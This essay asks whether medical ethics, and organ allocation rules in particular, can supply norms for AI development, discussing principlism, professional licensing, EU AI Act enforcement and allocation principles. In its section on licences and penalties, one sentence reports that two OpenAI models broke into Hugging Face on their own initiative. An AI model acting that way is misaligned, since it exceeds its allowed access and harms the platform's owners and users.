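# Medical ethics as a source of norms for AI: what organ allocation offers to AI design

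## The four principles of medical ethics and how a donated organ is allocated

Medical ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how doctors, hospitals and health authorities ought to treat patients. Since the late 1970s, its best-known framework has been a set of four principles. When companies, governments and professional bodies began to write ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence in the 2010s, many adopted a close variant of that set. These principles are too general to settle hard cases, so medicine relies on more detailed rules. Organ transplantation has some of the most detailed rules, because there are fewer organs than patients who need them, and somebody has to decide within hours who gets each organ.

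### The four principles

The framework grew out of a research scandal. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis in the area around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated. After the study became public, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission on research with human subjects. The commission's Belmont Report of 1978 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A year later Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which covered medical care as well as research and listed four principles.

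Respect for autonomy means letting people who are able to decide make their own choices. A surgeon who has explained an operation accepts the patient's refusal, even if the surgeon thinks it unwise. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, as when a cardiologist presses for an early transplant because a man's heart is failing. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, so the cardiologist should not give that man a continuous infusion of heart stimulants he does not need, since the drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm. Justice concerns who gets the benefits of medicine and who bears its burdens. For example, a hospital with one free intensive-care bed may not hold it for a friend of the director.

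The approach built on these four principles is called principlism. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another in the case at hand, and the four have no fixed ranking. Reaching a decision requires specifying the principles and balancing them. Specifying a principle means narrowing it until it is clear what to do, for whom and under which conditions. When principles conflict in a particular case, balancing them means judging which has more weight and giving reasons.

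Living kidney donation requires both specifying the principles and balancing them. A surgeon takes an organ from a healthy person who gains nothing medically, which seems to breach non-maleficence. "Respect autonomy" is too vague to guide the surgeon, so medical ethics specifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs* explains that consent counts only if the donor gives it freely, understands the risks and has the capacity to decide. Some writers also specify harm, arguing that a woman who is not allowed to donate to her brother can be harmed by grief or years of caring for him, so donating may leave her no worse off overall. Transplant teams then weigh the risk to the donor against the benefit to the recipient. They go ahead with kidney donation because fewer than one American donor in 10,000 dies within 90 days of the operation and the recipient stands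 to gain a great deal. They would not take a mother's heart to save her child, however sincere her consent.

Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who coined the term "principlism", objected that the four principles come from rival moral theories and are not systematically related, so they often lead to conflicting conclusions. Defenders answer that people who would never agree on a theory can still agree on the principles. That answer is fairly convincing for a hospital ethics committee, which can discuss each case, but less so for a national waiting list, where someone has to decide in advance how to weigh the principles and then apply that weighting to thousands of people.

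### From medicine to AI guidelines

Mittelstadt (2019) reports in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles or values for AI, and cites a review which found that many had converged on principles very similar to the four of medical ethics. Luciano Floridi and colleagues borrowed most openly. Their 2018 AI4People framework kept beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice under their medical names and added a fifth principle, explicability, which holds that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and find out who is answerable for it. The motive for adding it is obvious, since a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons, but the developers of a machine-learning system often cannot fully explain its outputs.

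The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed four principles for "trustworthy" AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The first three correspond to medical principles with slightly different names. Explicability is new, and beneficence is no longer a separate principle.

In medicine, the principles give practitioners a shared language for difficult cases and guide health policy, while the drafters of AI guidelines mostly hoped to build them into the design of technology. Mittelstadt doubts that they can work in AI as they do in medicine, because AI developers have no counterpart to the patient whose interests come first. The AI guidelines adopted the principles but very little of the specification that medicine has added to them over the decades. The allocation of donated organs shows what some of that specification looks like.

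### The route of a donated organ

A patient with a failing organ first needs a referral to a transplant centre. Staff there assess her and use clinical judgement within written criteria to decide whether to put her on the waiting list, a step called listing. For a liver in the United Kingdom, the assessment must establish that a transplant is the best treatment for her, that she will be able to recover from it, that she can look after herself afterwards, and that she is more likely to live at least five years with a transplant than without one, according to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity. The five-year test rests on a statistical forecast, while judging whether someone will take her medicines and attend check-ups is much more subjective.

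Some patients never get onto the waiting list, so they are never ranked. A doctor may not refer them, the centre may turn them down, or, in some countries, they may be unable to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns that allocation can be scrupulously fair to the people on a list even when access to the list is unjust. The reasons permitted for listing decisions also differ from those permitted for ranking. An American transplant programme may consider whether a patient has abstained from alcohol for long enough when deciding whether to list her, but once she is on the list, nobody may rank her lower because drinking caused her disease.

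The decision to donate is separate from the decision about who receives an organ, and different people make it. Perhaps fewer than 1% of deaths happen in a way that leaves organs usable. In nearly every country with a transplant programme, a known refusal by the deceased stops donation. So does a refusal by the family, even where the law would let doctors proceed. In the United Kingdom, the law treats most adults who recorded no decision as having consented, but donation still needs the family's support. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT, 2026), which runs organ allocation in the United Kingdom, reported that families withheld support in 602 of 1,092 such cases over the previous year. Another 167 families overruled a relative who had registered or voiced a decision to donate. LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025) describes the process in the United States, where a local organ procurement organisation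 checks the donor register or asks the family, and medical tests then show which organs are fit to transplant.

The next step is allocation, which means ranking the people on the waiting list for this particular organ. A computer does this under rules that people set beforehand. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules. Procurement staff enter the donor's blood type, body size and location, and software from the non-profit organisation UNOS compares these with the data that hospitals have entered about their patients. The result is an ordered list called a "match run". UNOS's *How we match organs* explains that each match run is unique to the donor and the organ. Patients therefore have no fixed place in a queue. A single match run can contain thousands of names, and people have long disputed which criteria, such as medical urgency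 or time spent waiting, should decide their order.

When the British Liver Trust described Britain's liver allocation scheme, during a review due to report in summer 2025, how a donor had died determined whether a formula or doctors chose the recipient. For livers from donors who had died of a brain injury, about half the supply, an algorithm calculated a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient and each available liver, and NHSBT offered the liver to the patient with the highest score in the country. This scoring covered most adults on the list. Livers from donors who had died after their hearts stopped went to the nearest liver transplant centre, where doctors chose the recipient.

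A high rank brings an offer of an organ, which the transplant team or the patient can still refuse. American procurement staff send electronic offers to transplant hospitals in the order of the match run, according to UNOS's *Is it really a list*. Each team studies the donor's records and judges whether the organ suits its patient, a decision called offer acceptance. For a liver, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients' *Getting a transplant* explains that the centre reviews the offer first and contacts the patient only if it considers the donor a good match. She can then refuse and stay on the list, but she has no say over offers the centre has already declined for her.

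Plans can change even after that. In August 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant described a 26-year-old woman from Coventry who received a heart meant for someone on the super-urgent list. That patient turned out to be too ill for surgery, and the doctors needed another recipient who lived nearby. They could not be certain her transplant would go ahead until she was under anaesthetic.

After the operation, the patient and her doctors decide on medicines and check-ups, as in ordinary clinical care. Her results can also affect how the system ranks later patients. According to the US government's *Transplant System Infographic*, the Scientific Registry publishes information on patients before and after transplant, and OPTN revises its policies in light of past transplants, with feedback from transplant professionals and the public before its board votes.

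### One patient and everyone who waits

On 31 March 2026 the active UK waiting list held 8,280 people, 6,813 of them waiting for a kidney alone, according to *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). This excludes patients whom doctors have temporarily suspended from the list. The list has grown by about a third from 6,260 four years earlier, while the number of transplants a year has risen by only 6%, to 4,602. By September NHSBT put the number waiting at 8,700, according to Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after ‘sharp’ decline in organ donation*. Over the latest year 434 patients died on the list, and doctors removed another 899 because their health had deteriorated. NHSBT adds that many of those removed would have died soon afterwards.

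In the United States, 106,454 people are waiting for an organ, according to a government count cited by the non-profit Help Hope Live. That figure is a snapshot, while SRTR's count of 167,230 includes everyone who was on a list at some point during 2024. The gap between the two kinds of count can be wide. In the United Kingdom, for example, 570 people were waiting for a liver at the end of March 2026, while 902 had received one from a deceased donor in the preceding twelve months.

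With a shortage on this scale, an organ given to one patient is unavailable to all the others who could have used it. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, an ethical analysis for transplant doctors, adopts a description of the waiting list as "functionally a zero-sum rationing process", in which shortening the wait for some patients lengthens it for others. Medicine as a whole also works within limits, but they are usually harder to see. For example, a family doctor who prescribes an antibiotic does not take it from another identifiable patient.

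Transplant doctors have two duties that can conflict. They owe loyalty to the patient in their care, and the American Medical Association's *Ethical Considerations in the Allocation of Organs and Other Scarce Medical Resources* (1993) treats service to patients, in line with their interests and wishes, as the fundamental mission of medicine. They are also stewards of a shared supply of organs, with a duty to be fair to everyone waiting. Suppose a surgeon's patient is ranked second for a liver. She knows him and has met his children, and her duty to him is a reason to get him that organ. The person ranked first is a stranger in another hospital. If she finds a way to move her patient up, she will probably never learn whom she harmed. OPTN calls such a person a "statistical victim".

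The four principles do not remove this conflict, because their meaning depends on whose good is at stake. For the surgeon, beneficence means helping one man. For the allocation system, OPTN combines beneficence and non-maleficence into utility, the principle of producing the greatest total benefit from the available organs, and considers justice alongside it. An act can therefore help a patient and still violate the system's principles. For example, OPTN accepts that a doctor who escalates treatment only to raise a patient's priority may sometimes serve that patient's interests, if an earlier transplant is worth the added risk. It still condemns the practice as a breach of both justice and utility.

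OPTN does not expect individual doctors to balance the two duties. It argues that loyalty to a patient is too strong, and that even a well-meaning doctor may be unable to weigh justice against utility case by case. Standard criteria and safeguards are meant to protect the other patients. Doctors can still advocate for their patients within the rules, and the American Medical Association asks them to explain the allocation policy to patients who are denied a scarce resource. Doctors also still take part in allocation, since they decide whom to list and whether to accept an offer, and their hospitals supply the data the software uses for ranking.

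Public trust is similarly divided. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) cites a 2019 survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed that the American system distributes organs fairly, but about half did not trust it to give minority patients and poor people an equal chance of a transplant. These answers are compatible if the unfairness arises at referral and listing, before patients are ranked, though the figures alone don't show whether respondents had this in mind.

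## Whether norms can be carried over from medicine to AI

When the drafters of AI guidelines took over the principles of medical ethics, they relied, mostly without spelling it out, on an argument from analogy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In medicine, a few general principles improved the way doctors and researchers behave.
2. People who build AI face ethical problems much like those in medicine.
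3. So the same principles should improve the way people build AI.

An argument like this holds only if the two fields also share whatever made the principles work in medicine.

Mittelstadt, whose 2019 critique of the analogy between medicine and AI later authors often return to, grants that principlism has strongly influenced medicine, but adds that doctors rarely appeal to the four principles directly when they decide about a patient. They follow hospital policies and precedents that others have worked out with the principles in mind. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies back those policies. Medicine is therefore good evidence that principles work alongside such institutions, but offers hardly any that they work without them.

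The philosopher Véliz, in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, calls the analogy between the problems of the two fields "quite close". For most of history doctors had the maxim "do no harm" and no help in deciding what it meant. Google's early motto, "Don't be evil", likewise gave its engineers little guidance. Medicine changed in the 1970s, after scandals such as Tuskegee and after new machines raised questions that medical training does not answer. The mechanical ventilator, for instance, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and somebody had to decide whether such patients were dead and whether surgeons could take their organs. Véliz thinks technology companies have reached a similar point.

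She also sees limits to the comparison, since digital technology is more political than medicine and private companies have more power over it. Much of what she wants to borrow is institutional. Independent bodies would write the codes of ethics, and every technology company would have an ethics committee that could block grossly unethical projects. Committee members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended. This argument is stronger than the three-line version because it carries over some of medicine's institutions along with its principles.

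Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, defends the principles without relying on the analogy between AI and medicine. Beauchamp and Childress traced them to a "common morality" that they believed applies to all people, and building an AI system is human conduct like any other. On this view, a programmer must avoid doing harm for the same reason a surgeon must, whether or not their jobs are alike. That may well be right, but it doesn't address Mittelstadt's doubt that the principles will change what developers do, since people can ignore a principle that binds them. Ratti leaves it to each community to turn principles into standards and rules, but Mittelstadt argues that AI developers lack the means to do this. He names four things that medicine has and AI development does not: a common aim backed by fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting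 principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

### Whose interests come first

A doctor has a fiduciary duty to put her patient's interests ahead of her own. Mittelstadt thinks this duty, and the shared aim behind it, explain much of the success of principles in medicine. A doctor and a patient may disagree about an operation, but both want the patient to get well, so they can work on an ethical problem together. An AI company has customers and shareholders, and the people its product affects are often neither, so deciding what is ethical becomes a contest between interests. When a court buys software to help with sentencing, for example, the defendant did not choose the product and the developer owes him no special loyalty.

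Like AI companies, hospitals have budgets to balance, and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt calls these similarities superficial, because strict regulation stops hospitals and drug makers from sacrificing patients to profit. This slightly weakens his case, because if regulation keeps a hospital loyal to its patients, it might do the same for an AI company, whatever the company's aims.

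*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) looks at the same problem from the employee's side. In its example, developers find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting it would make the product perform worse. When they tell their managers, the managers show no interest and may threaten to replace them. Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but each one who refuses risks losing their job, so most carry on. Companies face a similar dilemma, since a firm that slows down to fix its product may lose out to a rival that doesn't. The example generalises from conversations with developers at conferences, so it can't show how common such cases are, but the incentives it describes are plausible.

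Véliz proposes that companies holding personal data owe their users a fiduciary duty of loyalty, as doctors do their patients. A more literal version appeared in September 2026, when the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, published a model bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the bill would license companies to provide clinical care through AI, sometimes without a human supervising each case, and would recognise a "provider–patient relationship" with patients who rely on it. Licences would be fairly easy to get, since a company that waited more than 90 days for a state's decision would receive a provisional one based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions and passed neither. Even if a state adopts the bill, it will cover only AI that treats patients, so nobody will yet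 be required to put the defendant or the job applicant first.

### Norms without a profession

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor is. Mittelstadt traces this work from the Hippocratic Oath to the American Medical Association's current code, which gives detailed opinions on many practices. Terrible failures prompted some of the most important revisions. Nazi experiments on prisoners, for example, led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. Computing's two largest professional associations, the IEEE and the ACM, have codes of ethics, but these are short and fairly abstract.

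Better norms for AI will probably not come easily. A surgeon often sees quickly what an operation has done, while someone who chooses training data may never learn whom the choice harmed. Large teams in several countries build a single system that no one person fully understands. When nobody could have predicted the result, it is hard to say what a good developer would have done.

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, replied that this kind of criticism overlooks one of the two roles principles play. They are a starting point for writing rules, and she largely agrees that AI has difficulty there. But they also shape a profession's culture. "Do no harm" is an obvious sentiment and too vague to be an instruction, but medical students hear it repeatedly because it affects how they see a problem and which solutions occur to them. Culture also changes how people follow rules. A doctor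 who cares about autonomy will make sure her patient understands an operation, while one who thinks the doctor knows best will get the signature and move on. Seger therefore wants principles to support regulation, not replace it.

The evidence supports Seger's claim that culture matters, but it suggests that publishing principles is not enough to create that culture. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis of professional codes in general, which found that merely having a code makes no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes do have an effect when an organisation builds them into its culture and actively enforces them. In *From Principles to Process*, Yilma (2025) makes the related objection that principles left to the will of AI companies are likely to have limited influence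 on the technology.

An oath would be one way to build a culture. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025), a surgeon, proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and offers the wording as a first draft for people who know the field better. Some of the promises are too broad to guide decisions, such as using one's skills to "improve human life, not diminish it". Others are specific enough for an engineer to know when she is breaking them, such as the promise not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. An engineer who kept that promise against her employer's wishes would still be in the position Strümke and colleagues describe.

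Companies have meanwhile begun to write norms for the models themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Documents of this length can include detail that the guidelines of the 2010s avoided, and in that respect the gap with medicine has narrowed. But individual companies still write them, and Véliz warned in 2019 that a company can change its code whenever it likes, sometimes without telling anyone, whereas a hospital cannot rewrite the ethics of its profession. A code for models also does not cover when engineers should refuse an order.

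### Agreement on a word

Almost every set of AI principles includes fairness, but Mittelstadt thinks this agreement is misleading. He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", words whose meaning depends on a person's wider moral and political beliefs. Two developers of a hiring tool can both pledge to be fair, even if one means that the tool should apply the same test to everybody and the other means that it should make up for the disadvantages some applicants have faced. They will discover this disagreement only when they have to build the tool.

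The disagreement also limits what consensus can justify. Developers make a new value judgement each time they turn a principle into more specific norms, and then into technical requirements, so consensus on the principle does not justify the final requirements. In medicine, ethics committees and professional boards have argued over such steps for decades and revised the results. AI has methods for bringing values into design, but by 2019 researchers had tried them mainly in universities, where there is less commercial pressure to drop them.

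Ratti objects that critics expect principles to work as rules. People follow rules but weigh principles against each other. Like a constitution, principles give general direction and leave the details to others. The comparison is good, but it supports Mittelstadt as much as Ratti, because countries with constitutions usually have courts to settle what those constitutions mean.

A dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic shows what can happen without such a body. Some governments wanted contact-tracing apps to send data to a central database, where researchers could use it to fight the disease, but security experts feared privacy breaches. Nyrup (2021) points out in *From General Principles to Procedural Values* that both sides could accept beneficence and still disagree about how much privacy to give up for it.

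A doctor can often resolve a conflict of this kind by explaining the options and letting the patient choose. Nyrup argues that this fails when the benefits and risks fall on different people. A contact-tracing app works only if enough people use it. If enough people share their data, developers can train a system that infers private facts about those who refused. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, but a majority vote could override people with good reasons to object, such as the gay activists who opposed reporting HIV infections by name in the 1980s because they feared discrimination.

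*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) draws on research in which software practitioners were generally familiar with ethical principles but had trouble applying them, for both technological and human reasons.

Law has begun to supply some of the missing detail. Yilma describes AI principles as, in part, "a temporary way station" on the road to legislation, at least in Europe, where official ethics guidelines came before the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, which turns part of the vague principle of explicability into something an inspector can check. Rules on harder questions have been delayed. A July 2026 law postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The requirements for the uses listed in the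 act's Annex III, which include recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, developers of a hiring tool will have to work out fairness largely for themselves, apart from what existing discrimination law requires.

### Licences and penalties

A patient harmed by a doctor's negligence can sue, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Mittelstadt found little of the kind in AI. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but the expelled member can go on writing software because most countries do not require a licence for that.

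He suggests licensing AI developers, beginning with those who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that states license doctors and other professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. Strümke and colleagues would require a licence for work on all medium-risk and high-risk systems, with national associations keeping a register and writing the code of ethics. They expect that a developer could then refuse unethical work without much fear of losing her job, because any licensed replacement would have to refuse it too.

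Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a fuller scheme. Engineers would need standard training and a licence to build commercial AI, and professional tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public. Her main example is the rush in 2020 to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds, some within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, which would be malpractice under Sharma's scheme. The reviewers judged none of the tools ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some.

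Sharma's opponents ask what standard a tribunal would apply. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard of care, because the field is young and they have not agreed on good practice. Sharma answers that this is a reason to create the profession, which would push engineers to agree. She has a point about basic errors like those in the Covid tools, which reviewers could recognise without a new code. Her answer is less convincing for harms that arise from many small choices by a large team, because a tribunal would struggle to find the person responsible. Strümke and colleagues admit that nobody has settled who counts as an AI developer, and that licensing may not have the effect they hope for. Sharma also recognises that members of a licensed profession can use its rules to keep out competitors.

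Licensing remains a proposal. Sharma was still arguing for it in an October interview with Gosier (2026), *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*. She called it "not a quick fix" and said engineers first need ways to meet and share what they know.

Accountability has grown instead through laws aimed at companies. Mittelstadt had asked for something like this because he thought focusing on individual developers lets unethical businesses escape criticism. In the European Union, rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after gaining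 these powers, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

These powers are real, but the office that uses them is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has a staff of 36. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*,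 reports his criticism and adds that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. The worried employee can report violations there, but the channel does not give her the right to refuse an order and keep her job.

The person using AI may be easier to hold responsible than the company that made it. A British legal taskforce concluded in 2026 that professionals in England and Wales may be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen. A doctor who relies on a faulty model could therefore be sued and have to answer to her medical board, even though the developer might face no action.

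### Whether transplantation is a better source

Mittelstadt mostly compares AI with bedside medicine, where a doctor serves a patient and both want the same thing. Mittelstadt fears that ethical decisions in AI will be competitive, but competition is normal in organ allocation, where patients share a waiting list. An unfair move up that list also harms "statistical victims" who are as distant from the surgeon as the people an AI developer affects but never meets.

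Organ allocation depends less on goodwill because published rules determine how patients are ranked. Surgeons do not have to agree on what justice requires before each organ is allocated. This suggests that AI's lack of a common aim, the difference from medicine that has changed least since 2019, may be less of an obstacle than Mittelstadt thought, provided that the rules are specific and someone enforces them.

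Nyrup reaches a similar conclusion from public health ethics, which deals with decisions that institutions make for whole populations. He recommends "accountability for reasonableness", which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care. It requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and allow appeals, with some form of regulation to enforce these requirements. People can then accept a decision as legitimate even if they think it wrong, as they might accept an acquittal after a fair trial. Nyrup wrote about digital health and expects the approach to need changes there. But because it was developed for rationing, it fits organ allocation more directly than rules about consent at the bedside do.

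Many AI systems are more like an organ waiting list than a doctor's consultation. A system that screens job applicants applies one policy to thousands of people, most of whom never meet its developers. Allocation rules are probably the better model for such systems. The ethics of bedside medicine is more useful when a system advises one person who trusts it, since the idea of a fiduciary duty is hard to replace in that setting.

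Transplantation still depends on the medical profession. Doctors and hospitals decide which patients to list and supply the data used to rank them, and the formula gives a patient the same priority whether a drug is necessary or a doctor gives it only to raise the patient's rank. The rules therefore depend on the honesty of people who have trained for years and could lose their licences. An AI regulator that copied the published criteria would still have to find out whether companies were telling it the truth, which will be difficult with a few dozen staff.

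National organ allocation bodies have a kind of control that no AI regulator has. A hospital that wants an organ from a deceased donor generally has to go through the national system, whereas an AI company can launch its product in another country first. The European Commission's power to restrict access to the European market comes closest, but it affects only companies that want to sell there.

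Everyone on the waiting list agrees that surgeons should transplant the organ into somebody. People affected by facial recognition often disagree about whether the police should have it at all, and a rule for ranking claims cannot settle that disagreement.

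## Urgency, benefit, equality and waiting time

People can disagree about who should receive a donated organ. Suppose four patients could use the one liver available. Their doctors have estimated how many of the next five years each patient would live, on average, with and without a transplant.

| Patient | Years lived without a transplant | Years lived with a transplant | Transplant benefit (years) | Months waited |
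|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6 |
| C | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 30 |
| D | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 36 |

A has about ten weeks to live. B would gain the most from the operation, C would live longest after it, and D has waited longest. Even if the doctors knew every number in the table exactly, they would still have to decide whether A's danger matters more than the extra months B would gain.

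Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, make the same point about medicine in general. Doctors can use medical facts to estimate how long a patient will live, but every medical criterion for allocating organs involves value judgements. They examine eight simple principles and find none that works alone. Some are insufficient because they leave out something that matters, but can still form part of a larger system. Others are flawed because they let something irrelevant affect the decision, so a fair system has to exclude them.

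OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* adds respect for persons to the principles of utility and justice. Justice here means distributing benefits fairly, and respect for persons requires, among other things, that patients can find out how the rules work. In the example, B and C can appeal to utility, while A and D would appeal to justice. Respect for persons does not favour any of the four, but it does entitle each of them to an explanation.

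### Urgency, expected outcome and transplant benefit

Sickest first gives the organ to the patient who would die soonest without it, which here means A. The best argument for this rule is that the others may get another chance and A will not. This argument is stronger for livers than for kidneys. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most patients in rich countries whose kidneys fail can go on dialysis, while most people with acute liver failure will die without a transplant.

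The standard counterexample to treating the sickest first is a patient so ill that a transplant would give him only a few more weeks. The principle still puts him ahead of someone who would gain years. Persad and colleagues raise a deeper objection. The principle makes sense if the shortage is temporary, since doctors can save the sickest patient now and the others later. In a permanent shortage, saving another patient later means denying an organ to someone else. That patient's disease also progresses while she waits, and by the time she is the sickest, she may be worse off than the first patient is today. Persad and colleagues therefore call the principle inherently flawed.

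That verdict seems too strong. If B has a good chance of another offer within eighteen months, giving this liver to A may well save them both, though someone further down the list would then miss out on that later offer. How much weight urgency deserves depends partly on how often organs become available, which varies by organ and blood type.

Ranking by expected outcome gives the organ to the patient who would live longest with it. The reasoning is that organs are too scarce to give to people who will soon die anyway. This ranking also gives doctors a reason to keep their patients healthy, whereas sickest-first allocation rewards hospitals for making patients look sicker. But ranking by outcome can favour a patient who gains little from the organ. C ranks first with 4.9 years but would live 3.5 of them without a transplant, so the liver adds only 1.4 years, the smallest gain of the four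 patients.

Transplant benefit avoids this mistake by subtracting the years a patient would have lived without a transplant, so it ranks B first. It is the right measure if the aim is to get as many years of life as possible from the supply of organs, and the UK's Transplant Benefit Score relies on it. Persad and colleagues discuss outcome and benefit together under "prognosis", although the two can give different rankings, as they do here.

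Allocating by benefit also has a counterexample, because it ignores how the years gained are distributed. Suppose B is 75 and a 20-year-old woman would gain 3.0 years from the same liver. B would still get it because B would gain about five weeks more, despite having already lived 55 years longer.

### Age, waiting, chance and past donation

Youngest first gives the organ to the patient who has lived the fewest years. Its supporters think the young have the strongest claim to help because an early death is the worst thing that can happen to someone. They add that favouring one age group differs from favouring one sex or race, because everyone who is 65 was once 25 and would have had the same priority then. A sensible person planning a whole life might choose this rule, since it improves the chance of reaching old age. Followed strictly, however, it would give an organ to a two-month-old baby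 before a 20-year-old woman, and Persad and colleagues think most people would find the woman's death worse. The rule also ignores how long the young patient would survive.

Under a waiting-time rule, D gets the liver after 36 months on the list. The rule needs very little information, and some doctors defend it as a natural lottery, since nobody chooses when to fall ill. But people do not join the list at random. Someone who could not take time off work for the tests joins late and stays behind. In the United States, well-off patients have also put themselves on several hospitals' lists. Persad and colleagues would exclude waiting time for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia is less critical of waiting time, which it treats as a rough proxy for fairness but one that anyone can check. It adds that a system that tried to adjust for each patient's circumstances would run into procedural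 problems.

A lottery gives every patient the same chance. It treats their lives as equally important and is hard to corrupt. It also stops tiny differences from deciding who lives. C and D differ by a tenth of a year in transplant benefit, which is probably less than the error in the forecasts, so it would be reasonable to draw lots between them. It would not be reasonable if one patient could gain 40 years and the other only four months.

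Reciprocity gives priority to people who have already helped others, here by donating an organ while alive. A woman who gave her brother a kidney accepted a surgical risk for someone else's benefit, which too few people are willing to do. If she later needs a transplant herself, she has some claim to priority in return. Reciprocity would fail as the only rule, because it would put her first even if she stood to gain a month and the next patient ten years. It is also hard to limit once it covers other kinds of merit. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that rationed dialysis machines favoured parents and churchgoers. Checking whether someone has donated a kidney is easier and requires no judgement of their character.

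### Complete lives and its critics

Persad and colleagues propose a "complete lives system" that combines principles they consider sound: youngest first, expected outcome, saving the most lives, and a lottery for patients who are roughly equal. In a public health emergency, it would also favour people whose work others need to survive, such as those who make vaccines. The aim is to help as many people as possible live through all the stages of life.

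They modify youngest first so that priority rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then declines. A teenager, unlike an infant, has received years of care and schooling and has plans that only a longer life can fulfil. To keep the rule from favouring the rich, they count the upbringing every child is entitled to, not what a particular child received. The system cannot be applied to the table above, which leaves out the patients' ages.

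Many readers objected that this is ageism. The reply is that it is not ageist to treat 65-year-olds differently because they have already had more years, though it would be if the reason were a stereotype. The philosophers Kerstein and Bognar defended sickest first, arguing that without it doctors would apparently not have to care who has the greatest medical need at the time. They also thought that an argument from investment would favour diplomats and business leaders, who have had even more spent on them than teenagers have.

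Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), in *Standing By Our Principles*, answer that nobody is entitled to a diplomat's training, so that training does not count. They also accuse their critics of assuming, rather than proving, that the person who is sickest now has the greatest medical need. They argue that when not everyone can be saved, the neediest are those who have not yet had a complete life and could benefit substantially. This is a fair reply, though their own definition of need assumes just as much.

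Kerstein and Bognar also complained that the system gives too little guidance, which is a stronger objection. For example, given a choice between saving one 20-year-old for four years and saving two 55-year-olds for two years each, Persad and colleagues lean towards the 20-year-old, but add that a lottery might be appropriate in this sort of case. They never meant the system to be an algorithm, and don't think it fails by leaving some cases open.

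Persad and colleagues then test the algorithm that Kerstein and Bognar suggest, which compares two options by calculating a ratio for each principle. Suppose doctors can save either two people for 30 years each or 80 people for one week each. The two would gain 60 years of life and the 80 about 1.6, a ratio of 37.5 in favour of the two. The ratio of lives saved is 80 to 2, or 40, in favour of the larger group. Because 40 is greater than 37.5, doctors following the algorithm would save the 80 for a week and let the two die. Persad and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but they concede that any appealing algorithm will have surprising implications. A national waiting list needs an algorithm anyway, because software cannot rank thousands of patients using a framework that leaves cases open.

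### MELD, a score for urgency alone

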